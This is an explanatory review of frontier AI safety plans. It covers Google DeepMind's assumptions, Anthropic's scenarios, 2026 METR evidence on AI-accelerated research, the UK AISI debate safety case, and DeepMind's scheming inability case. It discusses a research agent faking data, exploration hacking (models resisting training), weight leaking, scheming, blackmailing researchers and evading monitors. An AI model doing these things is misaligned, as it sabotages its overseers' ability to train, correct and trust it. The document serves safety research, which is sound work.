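Shah and colleagues are planning for AI systems that match or exceed 99 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They want to keep these systems from people who would misuse them, train them to pursue the goals their developers intend, and limit the damage if that training fails. They use the assumptions to choose between methods that would be ready soon and methods that might offer stronger guarantees but could arrive too late.

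Shah and colleagues first assumed that the current paradigm would continue, meaning that developers would keep using more computing power, more data and better algorithms to build systems that learn and search. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Sevilla and colleagues, whom they cited, looked for limits in electricity, chips, data and processing speed, and concluded that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's was feasible by 2030. Better algorithms had also halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Shah and colleagues knew of no other approach that came close to matching this one.

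They describe two ways in which this assumption could fail. If progress nearly stopped before AI became dangerous, much of their research would become irrelevant, but there would also be much less danger. If another paradigm took over, they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. This is unusually plain for a company document, but they define the current paradigm so broadly that the second case may never arise. Their examples of a real break are AI that makes little use of learning, and emulations of human brains. A radically new training method would not count, even if it made particular safety methods useless. The paper's opening summary also numbers only four assumptions and mentions the current paradigm just in passing, although that assumption is the one whose failure would make them rethink their approach.

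Shah and colleagues also assume that AI will not stop improving when it reaches the level of the most capable people. In 2024 the best chess program was rated 3643, while the highest rating any person had reached was 2882. That gap implies the program would score about 98.8 percent against the strongest human player in history. AlphaFold had also outperformed scientists at predicting the shapes of proteins. They looked for a principled reason why progress would stop at the human level and did not find one.

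If AI surpasses its overseers, people will not be able to judge its work unaided. The plan therefore relies on amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise AI systems, for example through debate. Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually do the vast majority of the intellectual work of making AI safe.

Shah and colleagues assume that nobody knows when such systems will arrive, but that 2030 is plausible. Expert forecasts had varied widely and had recently shifted to earlier dates. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, and in the 2023 survey that date was 2047. Because there may be little time, Shah and colleagues concentrate on "anytime" methods, which developers could add to their existing training process at short notice. They leave slower foundational research out of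 the plan, though they think it deserves investment too.

The fourth assumption is that AI might speed up its own development, because better systems would do more of the research that produces better systems. To see whether this could run away, the authors use a growth model that Erdil and colleagues had applied to software. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *I* the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of *A* is

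(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, β measures how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves, and θ is a constant. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware *c*. Software that is twice as efficient can then do twice as much research, so *I* equals *cA*, and the growth rate becomes

(1/A) dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

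Progress keeps accelerating if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1. Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. Values of 0.5 for λ and 0.6 for β would give this ratio, and growth would then slow by about 7 percent each time the software doubled in efficiency. Swapping the two values would make growth speed up by about 7 percent with each doubling. In four other areas of software, the median estimate of *r* was above 1, but the data were too limited to rule out a value below 1. The model overstates progress by ignoring the compute that experiments need, and understates it by holding hardware fixed.

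Economists disagreed about the wider question. Nordhaus thought a large acceleration was probably at least a century away, while in Davidson's model, the share of human intellectual work that AI can do could rise from 20 percent to nearly all of it in about three years. Shah and colleagues concluded only that rapid acceleration was plausible and that safety research would need AI's help to keep pace.

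Finally, they assume approximate continuity, meaning that AI's general abilities will not jump suddenly unless developers suddenly put much more compute, data or research effort into producing them. Progress can still be extremely fast in calendar time, as long as these inputs have grown to match. Their approach can tolerate rare, moderate surprises confined to narrow skills.

Large jumps have been rare in other technologies that many people were trying to improve, and AI's average scores across many tasks have mostly risen smoothly. Owen (2024) predicted results on two broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in compute, although that is a wide margin for a safety plan. Sudden gains on single tasks were more common, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct in one step.

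Assuming continuity lets Google DeepMind test its methods on each generation of models and prepare only for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next few generations. The plan puts off work on superintelligence and on the danger that a model's goals will drift as it learns new concepts while running. For goal drift, the plan at least includes an indicator to watch, which is how well models learn in this way.

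| Assumption | What would count against it | What would change in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | Progress stalls early, or another paradigm takes over | After a stall, the plan and the danger both matter less; after a takeover, the authors would rethink the plan |
| No ceiling at human ability | AI stops improving at the level of the best people | Not stated; people could check more of AI's work unaided |
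| Timelines are uncertain | Strong evidence that advanced AI is decades away | Not stated; foundational research would deserve a larger share |
| AI may accelerate AI research | Research becomes harder faster than AI can speed it up | Not stated; people would have more time to respond to problems |
| Approximate continuity | General ability jumps without a matching rise in inputs | Wider safety margins, which could become unaffordable |

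The three gaps in the last column are less serious than they seem, because assuming that AI may surpass people, arrive soon or speed up its own development makes the company more cautious. If those assumptions are wrong, the company mostly wastes effort. Assuming continuity makes it less cautious, because that justifies leaving some dangers for later. If progress isn't continuous, a dangerous ability could appear in a model that nobody had prepared for. Shah and colleagues describe the kind of jump that would worry them, but they give no numerical limits for its size or frequency.

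They expect to revise their assumptions, but the section that states them sets no date for doing so. Eight months later, Neel Nanda, a core contributor to the paper, returned to a version of the first assumption in his team's premise that the first truly dangerous systems will resemble today's language models.

### Assumptions outside the list

Several other assumptions are at least as important to the plan as the five numbered ones. The work on misuse assumes that dangerous abilities will first appear in frontier models from a few large developers. If such abilities came from combining many simple parts, a criminal could rebuild one part without its safeguards. The paper makes this point in its discussion of which risks the plan covers, rather than in the list of assumptions, which comes much later.

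The plan also needs other companies to take similar precautions. If only Google DeepMind protects its models, an attacker can use another company's. Shah and colleagues leave this problem to governance, which they call equally important, if not more so.

Third, the authors expect AI to accelerate safety and capabilities research at roughly similar rates in the near future, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets. If capabilities research sped up much more, safety researchers could fall behind even if every assumption on the list were true. In that case, the authors would want more investment in applying AI to safety. They don't say how to measure the two rates.

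### Evidence from 2026 on the pace of research

In April 2025, the case for acceleration rested mostly on economic models and surveys. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has since provided direct evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

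METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

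METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR's tests of public models also show rapid progress. METR measures how long people would take to do the tasks that AI can complete. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, found that this time was growing about tenfold a year and predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks. It found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's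 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The acceleration that Shah and colleagues called plausible therefore appears to have begun, but it is less clear whether it will run away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. But a single doubling of the pace is compatible with a value of *r* above or below 1, especially if a company is also adding staff and hardware. A growth rate that kept rising after accounting for those additions would be evidence of a runaway process.

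Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI deserves less than half the credit. METR had ruled out growth in the compute used for training, but companies also need compute to test research ideas. In the model Tadepalli uses, the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

To double the pace, AI would have to multiply research labour by about 3.5 if research compute stayed the same, but only by 2 if compute also doubled. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic had a strong incentive to add compute as AI made its researchers more productive, since their extra ideas would otherwise go untested. The dispute is partly about how to assign credit, because AI might be the reason Anthropic bought the extra compute.

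This dispute also matters for the continuity assumption, which a doubling of the pace doesn't break if research effort and compute rose enough to explain it. Checking this requires comparing the models' abilities with all the inputs, including the research done by AI, which is hard to measure. If analysts infer AI's contribution from how quickly models improve, their reasoning is circular, because they can explain any jump as a rise in research effort and no result could count against continuity. A separate measure, such as a trial of how much faster researchers finish the same work with AI, would avoid this.

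The assumption is specific enough for Anthropic to test, but outsiders can't yet make the comparison because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

METR's other results raise doubts about whether safety research will speed up as much as capabilities research. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of AI safety depends on such judgement, whereas models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer. Capabilities researchers need judgement too, for instance to choose a new direction, so the difference between the two rates may turn out to be small. An assumption about this difference would still be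 worth adding to Google DeepMind's list.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic published its views in March 2023, when it thought even the near future of AI was very difficult to predict. It divided the possibilities for how hard AI safety would be into three scenarios. It planned for all three instead of assuming one, and called this a portfolio approach.

| Scenario | What would be true | What Anthropic would do |
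|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are already largely enough to align advanced AI | Help to bring about beneficial uses sooner, reduce everyday harms, and perhaps help policymakers with wider disruption |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it | Identify the dangers, and find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
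| Pessimistic | Nobody can control systems that are much more capable than people | Collect evidence that safety methods cannot work, and sound the alarm so that institutions prevent dangerous AI |

Anthropic also described a nearly pessimistic world, in which people might halt AI progress while working on safety. It expected its research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenario. That scenario covers a wide range, from worlds where developers can keep improving their existing methods to worlds where mechanistic interpretability is the best hope.

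The document does best on the third test because it gives a response for every scenario, including one in which the company's own safety research fails. Few research agendas do this. The document also identifies failed attempts to make AI safer as a sign of the pessimistic scenario.

The sign would be difficult to use because Anthropic did not say how many methods would have to fail, how badly, or who would decide. It also warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, in which case years of good results could be misleading. It proposed to act as though the world might be pessimistic until it had enough evidence otherwise. This is a sensible default, but the document doesn't specify what evidence would be enough or which actions the default rules out.

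The assumption that safety researchers need frontier models is more important to Anthropic than the choice of scenario, and it is part of why the company builds them. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and methods such as debate work only on large models. Anthropic acknowledged that building these models could also speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. It promised to weigh the two concerns but gave no way to tell when the harm would outweigh the benefit. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace by late 2026 makes such a measure more necessary, although it doesn't show whether the company has reached that point.

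Anthropic predicted in 2023 that using AI in AI research could make the transition to advanced AI especially fast, and this prediction has held up well. In the same document, Anthropic wrote that coding models were already making its researchers more productive.

### Which world Anthropic thinks it is in

The 2023 document gives no probabilities for the three scenarios, and views inside the company ranged from very pessimistic to optimistic. In a tiny play-money prediction market, *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, traders bet on which scenario Anthropic would say, before 2030, that it was in. They gave the intermediate scenario a 56 percent chance and no statement a 29 percent chance. These prices mean little because so few people traded, but the market was still open in 2025, which suggests Anthropic had not clearly named a scenario by then.

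In 2025 Anthropic's alignment team published a list of research directions for other researchers to take up. The team wrote that current AI systems did not pose catastrophic risks mainly because they lacked the necessary abilities. This fits all three scenarios, since weak systems would be safe even if strong ones could never be. The team also described the future worlds in which its research matters as those with a substantial risk of catastrophe. This condition of success excludes the optimistic scenario from the worlds the team was working for, but it does not indicate how likely that scenario is.

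In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. A slowdown resembles the 2023 plan for a nearly pessimistic world more than the plan for an intermediate one. But Amodei was concerned about speed, and fast progress can be dangerous even if alignment is solvable, because researchers may not solve it in time. The scenarios sort worlds by how hard alignment is, not by how much time there is to solve it, so they are a poor guide to the problem that Anthropic now seems most worried about.

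Outside reviewers had begun to treat the document as outdated before then. In late 2025, Arb Research gave four links for Anthropic's alignment agenda and labelled one, apparently the 2023 document, "an old vague view". The other three were more recent and more specific.

### Developers without a comparable agenda

The same catalogue lists no public alignment agenda for OpenAI, xAI or Meta. OpenAI had published one earlier. Shah and colleagues contrast their plan with OpenAI's 2022 aim of automating alignment research, since they regard automation as a way to accelerate the work rather than its main goal. Arb Research found no named successor to OpenAI's later Superalignment team. OpenAI's 2026 proposals for safety documentation cover individual training runs, so they don't replace an agenda that states what the company's research as a whole depends on.

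The reviewers covered Chinese developers only briefly. They wrote that these companies often did not attempt even ordinary safeguards and mostly released their models' weights as soon as training finished. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. This is a problem for Google DeepMind's plan to prevent misuse, which works only if every frontier developer keeps dangerous abilities out of attackers' hands.

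## The UK AI Security Institute's safety case sketch for debate

Debate is one of the oversight methods in Google DeepMind's plan. In May 2025, AISI researchers set out what would have to be true for debate to make a highly capable AI system safe (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*). They concluded that the safety argument was not strong with current techniques.

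### How debate training works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. They hoped honesty would be the winning strategy, because an opponent can expose a false claim. The judge does not have to understand the whole question, since the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until it is about something a person can check.

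*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. One AI system writes the code, and the other claims that a function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic disputes one step, which calls a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version. A person can now settle the debate by checking the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

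Buhl and colleagues apply debate to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They worry that it could sabotage this research, for example by faking experimental data. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and does work that would take people one or two weeks. Debates assess its actions, and the developer regularly retrains it on the results. At the end of the period, it hands over something like a research paper, and the developer resets the data centre. Before anyone uses the paper, a copy of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the paper must pass every time.

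### Four claims and five assumptions

Buhl and colleagues rest the case on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the fraction of mistakes stays below ε, a limit somewhat above ε′.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable harm.

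| Claim | Main assumptions behind it | Evidence a developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training reaches an approximate equilibrium | Exploration guarantees | A proof that efficient debaters can play this well, and tests showing that the models are not holding back |
| Mistakes are at most ε′ | No obfuscated arguments, stability, good human input | A proof about the rules of the debate, and trials with human judges |
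| The error rate stays below ε | Low-stakes setting | Checks that retraining is frequent enough and reaches every copy of the model |
| An error rate of ε is tolerable | Low-stakes setting | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

An exploration guarantee is evidence that a model is not losing much reward by deliberately avoiding certain strategies in training. Such evidence matters because training can reinforce only what a model tries. A model could avoid a high-reward strategy, for example to keep a strong counterargument hidden from people, and its scores would level off as if training were finished. Researchers call this exploration hacking. In 2025 nobody knew how to get an exploration guarantee. One suggestion was to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it had not been avoiding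 better strategies.

An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a standard test to learn quickly that the number is not prime. The liar then divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which, and there is no known fast way to do that. If the honest debater loses for failing to find the flaw, training rewards lying.

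AISI's answer was prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished when the sketch appeared. A prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and an estimator assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover earns a reward for showing that a probability is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false, the estimator can give each a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which claim is false either, so it can't do much better.

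This works only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the individual claims can't easily change the conclusion. If 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If only 50 do, one wrong study is enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only for the debate to be useful. Safety doesn't depend on it, because the prover loses when it relies on an unstable argument, even a correct one.

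Good human input means that judges usually reward the right answer. Random errors should average out over training, but the model would learn to exploit any bias that all judges share. In practice, a second model imitating the human judges would do most of the judging, so its imitation has to be accurate too. In earlier experiments, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when that advantage was small or absent.

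The sketch's introduction lists these assumptions, but others appear only in the body of the argument. A researcher's sense of which experiment is promising may be correct but impossible to defend step by step. A debater could also change a word's meaning from one claim to the next, and prover-estimator debate does not prevent this. Buhl and colleagues also assume that the agent is not extremely superhuman, so that it can't steer its own training by understanding how the training works. They leave two evidence boxes blank. One should support stability, and the other should show that exploration hacking is the main way training could fail to reach the right equilibrium. They describe their belief in the latter as "mostly a hunch".

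### The same error rate in two settings

A setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. The numbers in the following example are invented. If ε is 0.1 percent and the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, it makes one mistake per run on average. In the offline data centre, producing a convincing false paper takes 20 bad actions in a single run. If the same agent has internet access, one bad action is enough to leak its weights. To be cautious, the example treats every mistake as if it were as harmful as possible, as Buhl and colleagues do.

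| Setting | Bad actions needed in one run | Chance of disaster per run if mistakes are independent | Highest possible chance if the agent chooses when to make them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline data centre | 20 | Less than one in a billion billion | 5% |
| Internet access | 1 | 63% | 100% |

The 63 percent is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, the chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 actions. An error rate that is harmless in the data centre would probably lead to disaster within two runs on the internet.

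The last column shows why an average error rate can mislead even in the safer setting. An agent that makes no mistakes in 19 runs and 20 in the twentieth has an average error rate of 0.1 percent. A developer therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, or a separate check such as the repeated debates about the final paper. Those debates help less if the judges share a blind spot, because a false paper that exploits it could pass every time.

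Retraining can't remove all of the risk. Let *h* be the most harm that one decision can do, *k* the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and *T* the total number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total harm, compared with what a perfectly aligned system would do, grows no faster than in proportion to

hk√T + hε′T

Dividing by *T* gives the average harm per decision, hk/√T + hε′. The first term halves each time the number of decisions quadruples. The second term stays the same because it comes from mistakes that debate fails to penalise, and it is tolerable only if *h* is small.

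Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be used in low-stakes settings. They hope earlier systems could do alignment research under tight restrictions and help make later ones safe.

### Turning gaps into research problems

The sketch was also the first step in a plan for organising research. Pfau (2025) described the plan that April in a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, when the sketch was still a draft. AISI would write safety cases for promising approaches, find the gaps, restate them as precise problems, and fund many attempts at each. UK AISI's alignment team published a fuller version in its research agenda in May. The team expected that specialists in fields such as complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, could solve many of these problems without prior experience in alignment.

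For example, one way to approach exploration hacking is through a problem the team calls eliciting bad contexts. Given a model that appears to behave well, the researcher must find situations in which it would behave badly. An interpretability researcher can work on this without explaining the whole network. Meanwhile, a debate designer can assume that the problem will be solved and work on the remaining problems.

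The sketch is a post hoc reason for working on debate, since the method did not lead AISI to choose it. Irving had helped invent debate seven years earlier and was now one of AISI's research leaders. In a later research agenda, UK AISI explained that many of its alignment questions concerned debate because its teams and collaborators had worked on it. The alignment team also acknowledged that the problems on its list were not new, though the sketch clarified what a solution could assume and had to achieve.

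Buhl and colleagues say that the sketch formed the basis of the alignment section of AISI's research agenda. A member of the AISI team, replying to a comment on the team's agenda, wrote that the exercise had made exploration hacking look like a larger part of the alignment problem than before. The commenter did not expect debate to succeed but thought many of the smaller problems would be useful anyway.

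### Where the Alignment Project's money went

In July 2025, two months after publishing the sketch, AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research that offered to fund work on several of the sketch's gaps. One of its calls for proposals, *Computational Complexity Theory*, cites the sketch for the view that every existing debate protocol is inadequate in some way. It lists ten problems on improving them, such as finding a better definition of stability, designing a debate that prevents exploration hacking, and letting the estimator block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Another call, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, covers experiments on debate and on models that withhold their abilities during training.

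The grants are harder to trace to the sketch. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), the fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. Total funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Shortlisted applicants, who had already chosen their projects, worked with AISI to sharpen their theory of change before experts reviewed the full proposals and AISI decided which to fund.

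AISI described three projects to show the range of the first round:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. This is close to a problem in the complexity theory call.
- Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method with more predictable results. This bears loosely on the sketch's claim that training reaches the intended equilibrium.

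None of the three directly tests any of the sketch's five main assumptions. Other grants went to a project at the ELLIS Institute on whether models can tell that they are being tested, and to four Canadian projects. According to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026), the Canadian projects draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics. These examples are too few to estimate what share of the money went to gaps in the sketch, but they suggest that the sketch influenced what AISI asked for more than what it funded.

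Australia's industry department, one of the fund's partners, has funded work closer to the sketch, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). The paper cites the sketch and work by Bergemann and Morris. Its title recalls an open problem that Buhl and colleagues had listed, the gap between honesty and alignment.

The programme has since lost momentum. In early 2026, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* told applicants to expect a second round that summer, but a later notice on *The Alignment Project* said AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Irving and Pfau left AISI to help found Resolution, a non-profit that treats debate and related methods as one of several bets. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving explains that AISI had split its Safety Case Team into several teams because different risks needed different kinds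 of oversight. Irving's own technical advice had also broadened from mostly safety cases to a much wider range of subjects.

### What became of the assumptions

By late 2026, researchers had largely met one of the five assumptions in theory, by designing debates in which obfuscated arguments don't win. They still relied on the other four.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the prover-estimator protocol in June 2025, but their proof contained an error. According to a version of the paper dated July 2026, the original definition of stability limited changes in each claim's probability given the answers to other claims. The corrected definition limits changes in each claim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, computer scientists who did not write the original version, found and fixed the error. AISI had asked in its complexity theory call whether the definition was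 right, so this was the kind of specialist help it wanted, whether or not the call prompted it.

The corrected theorem also shows how much the second claim demands. Suppose that an argument has *d* levels and that, at each level, the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is at most ρ times the chance that any one supporting claim is wrong. To guarantee that mistakes are below a fraction 5δ, the theorem allows stability to fail on no more than this fraction of questions:

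δ / ρ^(d+1)

With δ = 0.01, ρ = 4 and three levels, the theorem guarantees that fewer than 5 percent of answers are wrong. This requires the agent to have stable arguments for all but one question in 25,600, and to be able to answer the smaller questions within them almost as often. Training must also get close enough to equilibrium that neither debater could gain more than 1/25,600 in reward by changing strategy, on a scale where the final human judgement is worth up to 1. A real training run may do better than the theorem guarantees, but only an experiment could show that.

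*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol. One debater breaks a claim into parts. The other either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or chooses one part to debate next. Suppose the first debater falsely says that most of 99 drug studies are favourable and names 66 as favourable. At least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so a random choice finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If claims are broken down this way over three levels, the chance of ending at a false claim is at least 1 in 64, and about 290 debates would find one with 99 percent probability. Checking everything would require judging 99³ claims, or nearly a million.

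The new guarantee applies to each question separately, whereas the earlier one applied only on average. A model could meet an average guarantee while making its mistakes on the questions where they do the most damage. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the opponent does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. More stable training should help support the claim that training reaches equilibrium.

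The sketch treated stability as a restriction that better protocols might relax. The newer protocol still requires stability and handles exactly the same problems as the earlier one. An accompanying proof shows that no protocol can do much better on these problems if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and using the answers. To go further, researchers will need to assume something about how people judge.

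*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes a different assumption, that at least one of the debaters is truthful. Its method uses only one AI system and saves the system's state as it answers. The person or program checking the system can then return to an earlier point and ask a different question, and the system can't adjust its answers to be consistent because it doesn't remember the first question. In an experiment with an image classifier in place of the human judge, the checker needed a median of about 76 judgements, even for a calculation that involved 67 million. The method requires a form of stability too: the conclusion must stay the same if a small share of the judgements change. It also fails if the system can keep notes that the checker doesn't rewind, so a developer using it on a research agent would have to restore the agent's files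 as well as its memory.

Exploration hacking now looks more like a real possibility. The agenda had asked researchers to train models to do it, and *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) did so. The models resisted training on biosecurity and AI research tasks but still performed well on related tasks. Some frontier models also reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. The experiments don't show how often models would resist training this way without being taught to. Resolution, where two of the sketch's four authors now work, still treats it as an open question whether practical training can reach the safe equilibria that debate theory describes.

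Progress on human input has been slower. In discussing its agenda, AISI's team proposed the weaker assumption that people are wrong on a small, unknown fraction of questions. The debate would report uncertainty whenever that many errors could change the answer. The proofs by Li and colleagues still assume that the judge's answers are correct. The condition that Guan and colleagues use could help, because a conclusion that holds when a small share of judgements change would also hold if people got that share wrong. None of these results makes a high-stakes setting safe, so the low-stakes assumption also remains.

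### How other sketches handle their assumptions

Several safety case sketches preceded the one by Buhl and colleagues. Goemans and colleagues (2024) sketched an argument that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Korbak and colleagues (2025) argued that monitoring and other controls could stop an agent from leaking data even if it tried. Balesni and colleagues (2024) considered how tests could show that a model is not scheming, or could not do serious harm if it were. All three rely mainly on tests of models, while Buhl and colleagues were the first to use a theory of training as their central evidence.

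Balesni and colleagues come closest to giving a separate list of assumptions. They state what would have to be true for each of their main arguments and acknowledge that developers could not yet show much of it. The debate sketch lists its main assumptions at the start and leaves the rest in the argument. In the cyberattack sketch, the important assumptions are steps in the argument. It assumes that the developer has thought of every serious kind of attack and that the test tasks are at least as easy as the real ones.

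Arguments based on tests are easier to refute. If a model completes the cyberattack tasks, the developer can no longer claim that the model lacks the ability. If people playing a hostile agent get data past the monitors, the argument for control is weakened. Clymer and colleagues went further in a 2025 example for safeguards against misuse. Their hypothetical developer measures how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, estimates the resulting risk, and keeps updating the estimate after release. New evidence can therefore overturn the case while the model is in use. This partly answers assurance engineers such as Feakins and colleagues, who object that work on alignment safety cases neglects the rest of a system's life.

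In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues set out the evidence needed to argue that a model cannot manipulate a company's staff, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. Buhl and colleagues mostly set this danger aside. In the scenario Buhl and colleagues describe, a second copy of the model advises researchers directly and could mislead or blackmail them, so the developer would need a separate safety case for that copy.

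The debate sketch names about a dozen defeaters, which makes it unusually clear about what could go wrong, but it gives no numbers for most of them. For example, if trial debates showed that human judges are systematically wrong 2 percent of the time, a reader of the sketch would not know whether that was too much. Buhl and colleagues list this uncertainty as one of the defeaters.

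## Google DeepMind's scheming safety case and its outside reviewers

Google DeepMind researchers have also written a safety case for a model that was already in use, unlike the system in the debate sketch, which nobody has built. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

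Google DeepMind argued that even a badly misaligned Gemini 2.5 Pro would lack the skills to do severe harm. This is called an inability argument, and it does not try to show that the model has good aims. It is attractive because researchers can test a model's skills much more easily than its motives.

A year later, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) published an outside review of the safety case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised the case for setting out its argument more openly than most public justifications for releasing a model, but they also found gaps that would matter to anyone relying on it to approve a deployment.

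### The argument

The case depends on two skills. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge and to look for more. The argument has two premises, which can be called the threat premise and the inability premise:

- **Threat premise:** to cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
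- **Inability premise:** Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these skills.

It follows that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. If H stands for the ability to cause such harm, S for stealth and A for awareness, the argument is

H → (S and A); not S or not A; therefore not H

This argument is logically valid because harm requires both skills under the threat premise, and the inability premise rules out having both. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject a premise.

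The inability premise is modest because it holds if the model lacks either stealth or awareness. Suppose that, after testing, researchers are 90 percent sure that a model lacks the stealth and 80 percent sure that it lacks the awareness (these numbers are invented). If the two doubts are independent, the chance that the model has both skills is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percent, so the premise is 98 percent likely to be true.

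But if the threat premise has a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.7 × 0.98, or about 69 percent. Better tests that raised the 98 percent to 99.9 would add about one percentage point, while raising the probability of the threat premise from 70 to 90 percent would add almost 20, so more evidence about that premise would help most. The remaining 31 percent is not the chance of a disaster, since a model may be harmless even if an argument for its harmlessness fails.

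The evidence for the threat premise is mostly informal. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) summarises the three routes to harm that the researchers considered: sabotaging code, research and people's decisions. They set the level of stealth an AI system would need by comparing AI systems with employees. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as those people.

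On situational awareness, the safety case appeals to expert consensus and cites two works, both of which Barrett and colleagues checked. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 account of how AI systems might take over supports the view that deliberate deception requires some awareness, but does not specify a minimum level. A 2024 paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues gives reasons why awareness matters, but also describes failures that do not require it, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its training is scored.

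### Test results and admitted doubts

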